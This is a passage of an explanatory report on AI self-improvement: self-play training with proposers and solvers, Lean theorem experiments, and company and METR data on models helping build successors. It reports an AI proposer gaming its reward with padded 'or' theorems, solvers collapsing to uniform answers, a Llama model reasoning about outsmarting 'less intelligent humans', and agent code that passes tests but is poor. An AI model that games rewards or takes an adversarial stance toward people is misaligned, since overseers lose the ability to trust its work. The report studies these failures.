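| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own answer | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter, the solver learned Python almost as well from agreement as from true outputs. Without the filter, performance fell close to zero in every configuration, even when both players learned from true outputs.

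The two solver rewards failed for different reasons. Under the agreement rule, a solver can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost never correct. Under the true-output rule, the proposer filled the training set with programs that have no fixed output. For example, a program might print a collection of words in an order that changes from run to run. A prediction that matches one run is then wrong for the next, so marking answers against a single run teaches the solver nothing.

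Results in the artificial language, whose programs cannot be ambiguous, support this explanation. Without a filter, the solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, and only those trained on agreement got worse. This limits the conclusion that no reward is enough without a filter, since rewarding true outputs prevented collapse where every problem had a definite answer, though it did not clearly produce learning. Even the filtered runs gained only 7 to 10 points in this language, on a test of 150 problems.

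The rise from 0.14 to about 0.7 in Python may include some learning of the answer format. Pu and colleagues did not run a format-only test like the one in the Self-Questioning study, so they could not separate format learning from other gains. This doesn't undermine the main result, because the difference between filtered and unfiltered runs is so large.

They also report what they call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the solver learned from agreement and there was no filter, the Python system collapsed faster if the proposer had access to true outputs. They suggest that such a proposer writes clean, well-formed problems, on which the solver more easily settles into identical answers. The evidence is a comparison of two runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the system with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not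 be general.

### How much a filter can leak

A real filter will sometimes make mistakes. Pu and colleagues tested how many a system can tolerate by letting through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. Both players in this test relied on their own answers.

| Failed programs admitted | Accuracy on the trained task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

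Training was damaged well before test scores fell. When only 5% of failed programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its actual accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test scores barely changed.

The results also depended on the choice of test. When 40% of failed programs got through, the solver could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average over a broader mix of tasks was 0.329, slightly higher than before training. That average fell below its starting value only when 70% of failed programs got through.

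Loosening the filter later in training didn't help either. After 150 steps with a strict filter, the researchers admitted 5% of failed programs, and by step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, the same rate did almost no harm when it applied from the beginning. Training runs of this kind may vary a good deal, which would make the exact threshold uncertain.

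Even with a perfect filter, the solver eventually stopped improving. It learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was contributing new problems, then more slowly until about step 440 as it practised on stored ones. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for training. Admitting more faulty programs did not increase the supply of useful problems. The limit was the proposer's ability to find new problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the solver.

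### A proposer that games its reward

A filter can check that a problem has a definite answer, but not that the problem is worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this limitation in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This checking guaranteed that every label was correct, so wrong answers could not be the cause of any stall in progress.

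They began with 3,323 theorems, mostly school and competition mathematics that software had translated into Lean, and tried to prove as many as possible. For each theorem still unproved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one. The solver attempted each theorem eight times, and Lean checked the proofs. A third copy of the model, the guide, marked how useful and how clearly stated each new theorem was. The proposer's reward was

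(1 − success rate) × guide's score

with nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30% in the batch.

The guide gave up to 5 points for relevance to the unproved theorem, up to 2 for a simple conclusion, and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduced the guide's score to zero. A theorem with three successes and five failures in eight attempts, and scores of 4, 1 and 1 from the guide, would earn 0.625 × 6 = 3.75 before the program rescaled rewards within the batch.

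When the researchers removed the guide's score, the proposer learned to earn rewards with unhelpful theorems that joined unrelated claims with "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original set, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Such theorems can be moderately hard to prove, since the solver has to separate the claims, but they teach it little about the original theorem. Although the solver had far more provable theorems to train on, it proved fewer of the 3,323.

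With the guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals. For one unproved theorem about side lengths, the proposer wrote a version that assumed a particular side was longest, which is one of the cases a full proof has to cover.

After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove with four attempts at each. Lean verified the proofs, so they are valid. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, with one success enough to count, and it was training on those same theorems. The comparison shows that a small model with a lot of computing can work through a fixed list, but it is little evidence of which model would do better on theorems new to both.

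Comparisons with the same small model are more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems never solved 1,346 of them. Self-play with the guide solved almost 10% of those, though it had also produced twice as many proof attempts and new theorems in total. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results to estimate the level at which each method would plateau, and the estimate was about 7% higher for guided self-play than for ordinary reinforcement learning. The curves assume a plateau, so they cannot show whether the system has one.

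The guide accounts for only part of this advantage. The estimated final share was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference not much larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit. Basing each new theorem on an unproved one mattered more. When the proposer wrote theorems without a guide or a target, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Running out of different problems

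Bad labels do not fully explain why R-Zero declined. The smallest model got worse in a round when 53.4% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved in a round when only 48.8% were. Huang and colleagues compare 70.6% with 48.8%, but the 70.6% comes from the smallest model's first round, when it was still improving. Even the smaller gap suggests another cause, which they suspect is model collapse through a loss of variety.

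R-Zero penalises repetitive questions. It groups questions in a batch that share many phrases and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies of one another, each one's reward falls by 0.25. Without this penalty, the score on mathematics fell from 49.1 to 45.8, a loss of about half the gain from self-play.

The penalty compares only questions in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat earlier questions in later batches. It also compares wording rather than mathematics, so a question about two trains and one about two leaking tanks can avoid the penalty even if they need exactly the same equation. *R-Diverse* and *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, both from 2026, focus on keeping self-set questions varied.

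Asking the model for variety is not enough. Chen and colleagues had their proposer write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. The problems were less varied than those from a proposer that learned alongside the solver, and the solver learned less from them. Showing the proposer some of its past problems and asking for something different seems to work better. When Zhao and colleagues removed those examples from Absolute Zero, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, a larger drop than when they left the proposer untrained.

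A fixed proposer also becomes less useful as the solver improves. In the Lean experiment, an untrained proposer supplied fewer and fewer useful theorems as the solver mastered the kinds the proposer tended to write. A trained proposer can move on to new kinds, but it can also learn to game its reward, so it needs the guide as well as the training.

The solver can lose variety as well. Bailey and colleagues tried a popular reinforcement learning method that made the solver's attempts at each theorem nearly identical. Success rates then clustered at zero and one, where the proposer earns nothing, so the proposer had almost no reward to learn from. The final result was no better than the same method achieved without self-play. They avoided this problem by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it solved in at most half its attempts.

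Any system that relies on agreement among the solver's answers has the same difficulty. Sharpening makes those answers more consistent, so the proposer has fewer problems left on which they differ.

### What people still supply

In R-Zero and Absolute Zero, no human writes the training problems or labels the answers. The results are good enough to show that these systems can do without human labels in training, whatever other concerns there may be.

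The pretrained model is a much larger human contribution, since the writing it learned from includes solved problems and working code. The gains depend heavily on how good that model is. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to the coding version of Qwen2.5, 7.0 to the general version and 3.2 to Llama 3.1, which was already much weaker at mathematics. The Lean system started from a model that had already been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean proofs.

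People also built Python and Lean, and those tools cover only problems that someone can state as a program or a formal theorem. Other problems need either a majority vote, which becomes less reliable as problems get harder, or a learned judge, which the solver may learn to exploit. The filter in the Python experiments is the same kind of outside check. The solver learned nothing without it, even though the filter never gives the solver an answer.

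The Lean experiment also needed target theorems and a carefully designed guide. The researchers read the proposer's output during a long trial run, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. They used GPT-4.1 mini to produce 2,048 examples of correctly formatted marks, and GPT-5 mini to remove theorems that seemed impossible to prove. Chen and colleagues likewise had to adjust their instructions by hand to get usable problems.

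One Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that a system that chooses its own problems still needs human oversight.

Users also need labelled tests to decide when to stop training, because another round can make the model worse. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model performed best after three rounds and lost 2.6 points in the fourth. The researchers could detect the drop only because they had mathematics problems with known answers. The solver's agreement with itself would not have shown it.

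## What is observed at the companies building the strongest models

Most of the self-play experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors have much stronger models and far more computing power, so their experience could show whether the early plateaus happen only at small scale. But these companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat their work.

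### Human data is still a large expense

Leading developers were still spending heavily on human-made data in 2025. That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which built its business on supplying labelled data. Part of that price was for Scale's chief executive, who moved to Meta, so payments at another supplier, Mercor, are a better measure of spending on human-made data. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training material. By October 2025 it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, according to TechCrunch, or about $550 million a year at a single supplier.

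*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training that combined human, synthetic and automatically checked data. The researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions. Programs marked its answers by comparing them with known results or by running its code on tests. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the released version, the researchers added several thousand worked examples, some of which human annotators had tidied up. They later added about 800,000 more, mostly written by models and then filtered.

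Automatic checking therefore saved people from writing most of the solutions, but it still relied on known results as labels. The market for specialists probably reflects the same limit, since a program can't mark a legal argument or a treatment plan until someone has decided what a good one contains.

### Models that help to build their successors

When these companies discuss self-improvement, they usually mean a model helping to develop its successor, rather than training on its own output. A researcher asks the current model to write code, run an experiment and analyse the result. If the experiment reveals a better way to train, the staff use it for the next model, which can then do more of the research. The current model contributes code, data and training methods to its successor, but its own parameters need not change.

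Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay with company data up to May 2026, explains the company's faster work in terms of coding agents, which are models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps. It does not mention adversarial training. The public accounts of OpenAI's progress also concern coding agents, and none credits a generator trained against a discriminator. At Anthropic, a copy of the company's model, Claude, looks for bugs in code before staff merge it, and other copies write most of that code. This looks a little like a discriminator judging a generator, but the essay does not describe training the two against each other. The companies keep most of their training methods secret, so they may use undisclosed adversarial methods.

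In September 2026, Anthropic also published the share of its research and development that Claude leads. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI released figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table gives the main results from both companies and the method behind each.

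| Measure | Earlier | Later | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Under 10%, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Records of who wrote each line |
| Speedup of a small training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | Timing, with tests of correctness |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude's judgement |
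| Better next step than the researcher's, in sessions that went off course | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Claude's judgement |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Claude's judgement |
| Agents' working days per human working day at OpenAI | Under 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, August 2026 | Total running time |

All six measures rose quickly, but none of them measures how fast the company's models improve. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code that passes its tests may also be poor. *Notes*, a page of short research updates from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reports a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half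 of the code by recent agents that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. On the same page, Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from standard economic assumptions that eightfold code output implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity.

The speedup test is the most controlled of the six. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Because the starting code and the checks stay the same, the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is good evidence that the models have improved at this kind of task. It does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, since the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

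Evidence about research judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 64% of the time, but the researcher had chosen badly in all 129 cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

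### A research project run by agents

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem that bears directly on the need for labels: whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's supervision. The score ran from 0%, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor were right 60% of the time and training on correct answers gave 80% accuracy, a method that reached 70% would score 50%.

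Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic releases. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and reliably tell which worked.

### What the broader company measures leave out

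Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

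Three of the measures in the table therefore depend on Claude's judgement. A model that rates models like itself too generously would inflate all three, and a change in the judge could be mistaken for progress. The figures may still be roughly right, and the timing test, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, supports the same conclusion.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 working days means that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that many agents run at once and that the figure doesn't show that research output rose 3.1 times. An agent that spends ten hours on a failed approach still adds ten hours to the total.

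*OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article by 龙 for the financial site Wallstreetcn, gives further details of the OpenAI data. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a good deal, so the company did not attribute the whole increase to agents. Deciding what to work on and whether to continue was still only a small share of what agents did.

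OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. A November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), added OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. This measure bears more directly on whether the models themselves improve faster.

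### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used Anthropic's version of this index, called AECI, to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic, though they used its models for free to analyze data.

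In the main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

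When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Most of METR's team settled on a speedup of about two for well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

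Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump, with much the same rate of progress before and after it. Newer models that Anthropic had not released made a lasting change of pace look more likely, although a slow period before October 2025 could still exaggerate the change.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the increase in speed, a rate of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train the models did not explain the change. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

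Staff also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Readers can't check METR's overall conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving its models' abilities. The assessment is still stronger evidence than the company's own figures, because outsiders chose the methods and wrote the conclusions.

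In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR did not find a system improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

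### The case for compounding gains

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose that methods normally account for 60% of progress and training compute for 40%. If the growth of training compute stays the same, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve at a multiple m of their old rate, where

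0.6m + 0.4 = 2

so m is about 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and she assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more work. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported in their polls. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't confirm that AI did.

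If AI already provides this much help and better models provide more, each generation should speed up work on the next. Cotra says a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of the bottleneck analysis.

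Anthropic also expects gains to compound, even if people still choose the problems. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. If people only set the direction, each can guide far more work.

### What could stop the feedback

The same essay describes Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. If AI does 90% of a project's work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 of its former time, so it is 5.3 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, it could only be 10 times faster. Anthropic has already seen this happen with code, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

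Diminishing returns could also cancel the effect of better research assistants. Whether they do is the central question in the economics of this feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. A simplified calculation shows why the answer is sensitive to small differences. Suppose one round of improvement doubles the available research labour, but the next equal improvement takes 1.5 times as much research. If research speed depended only on labour, the next round would take 75% as long (1.5/2). Later rounds would keep getting shorter, so progress would accelerate.

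Experiments also need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour doubles but research compute stays fixed, research becomes only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The next round then takes about 2% longer than the last, so progress slows slightly instead of accelerating, even though AI is helping just as much as before.

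Tadepalli also uses the model to question whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Faster researchers can make use of more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its research compute as its AI improved. Once he allows for this, AI's share falls below half. For example, if software progress became 2.5 times as fast because of labour alone, labour must have risen 5.3 times. If research compute had also tripled, labour would only need to have risen 2.2 times, and compute would account for slightly more than half of the change on a logarithmic scale.

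This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments to test ideas use computing power separately from training. But the share due to AI then depends partly on how it is defined, since better AI may have been the reason for buying the extra computers. The distinction matters for compounding because a model can write better code by itself, but someone still has to build and pay for more chips.

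Some sceptics underestimated the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is higher, although its lower alternatives overlap with that range. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier estimate by staff that AI had quadrupled their output. It proposes a stricter standard, under which AI would have to be as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings as well as writing code.

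METR's data can't yet settle whether gains compound, because they are consistent with both a shift to a faster steady rate of progress and continued acceleration. Cotra would argue that even a steady rate needs growing help from AI, because discoveries get harder. Distinguishing steady from accelerating progress will require several more generations of models, with records of the labour and computing that each one took.

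### Whether assistance counts as self-improvement

Part of the dispute is over what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some companies include any contribution from AI to the next model, while others reserve the term for AI that works with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in an article carried by ABC News that developers have for years used older models to write code for newer ones. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor gains and no great creative leaps. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical that this process will lead to a sudden take-off.

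Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, replied in the same article that companies are now much closer to large leaps. He considers pursuing them extremely dangerous. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also warned of the risks and said he hopes for a slowdown.

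However, a system's autonomy does not determine whether its improvements compound. Each improvement could make the next one easier at a company whose researchers direct thousands of agents, while a fully autonomous system might need ten times as much computing for each new gain.

The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues identifies the quality of the evaluator as the main limit on self-improvement. They rank evaluators from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that stronger evaluators are associated with stronger evidence of improvement. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In one study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, revision mostly improved fluency and style, and much less reliably made the translation more faithful to the original.

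The company data fit this pattern. Claude's largest measured gain was on a program whose speed and output a computer could check. The agents that studied weak supervision also had a clear score to raise. The survey used Anthropic's essay only to frame its questions, so it does not test whether the pattern holds inside companies. Its sample also favours recent papers that few researchers have had time to check.

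The survey divides the remaining human job of setting research directions into judging whether an idea has worked and choosing what is worth evaluating. Better evaluators could gradually take over the judging, but they do not help with the choosing. Only 139 of the 1,250 papers concern AI that carries out AI research, and the survey identifies the field's most neglected area as measurement reliable enough for governments to use.
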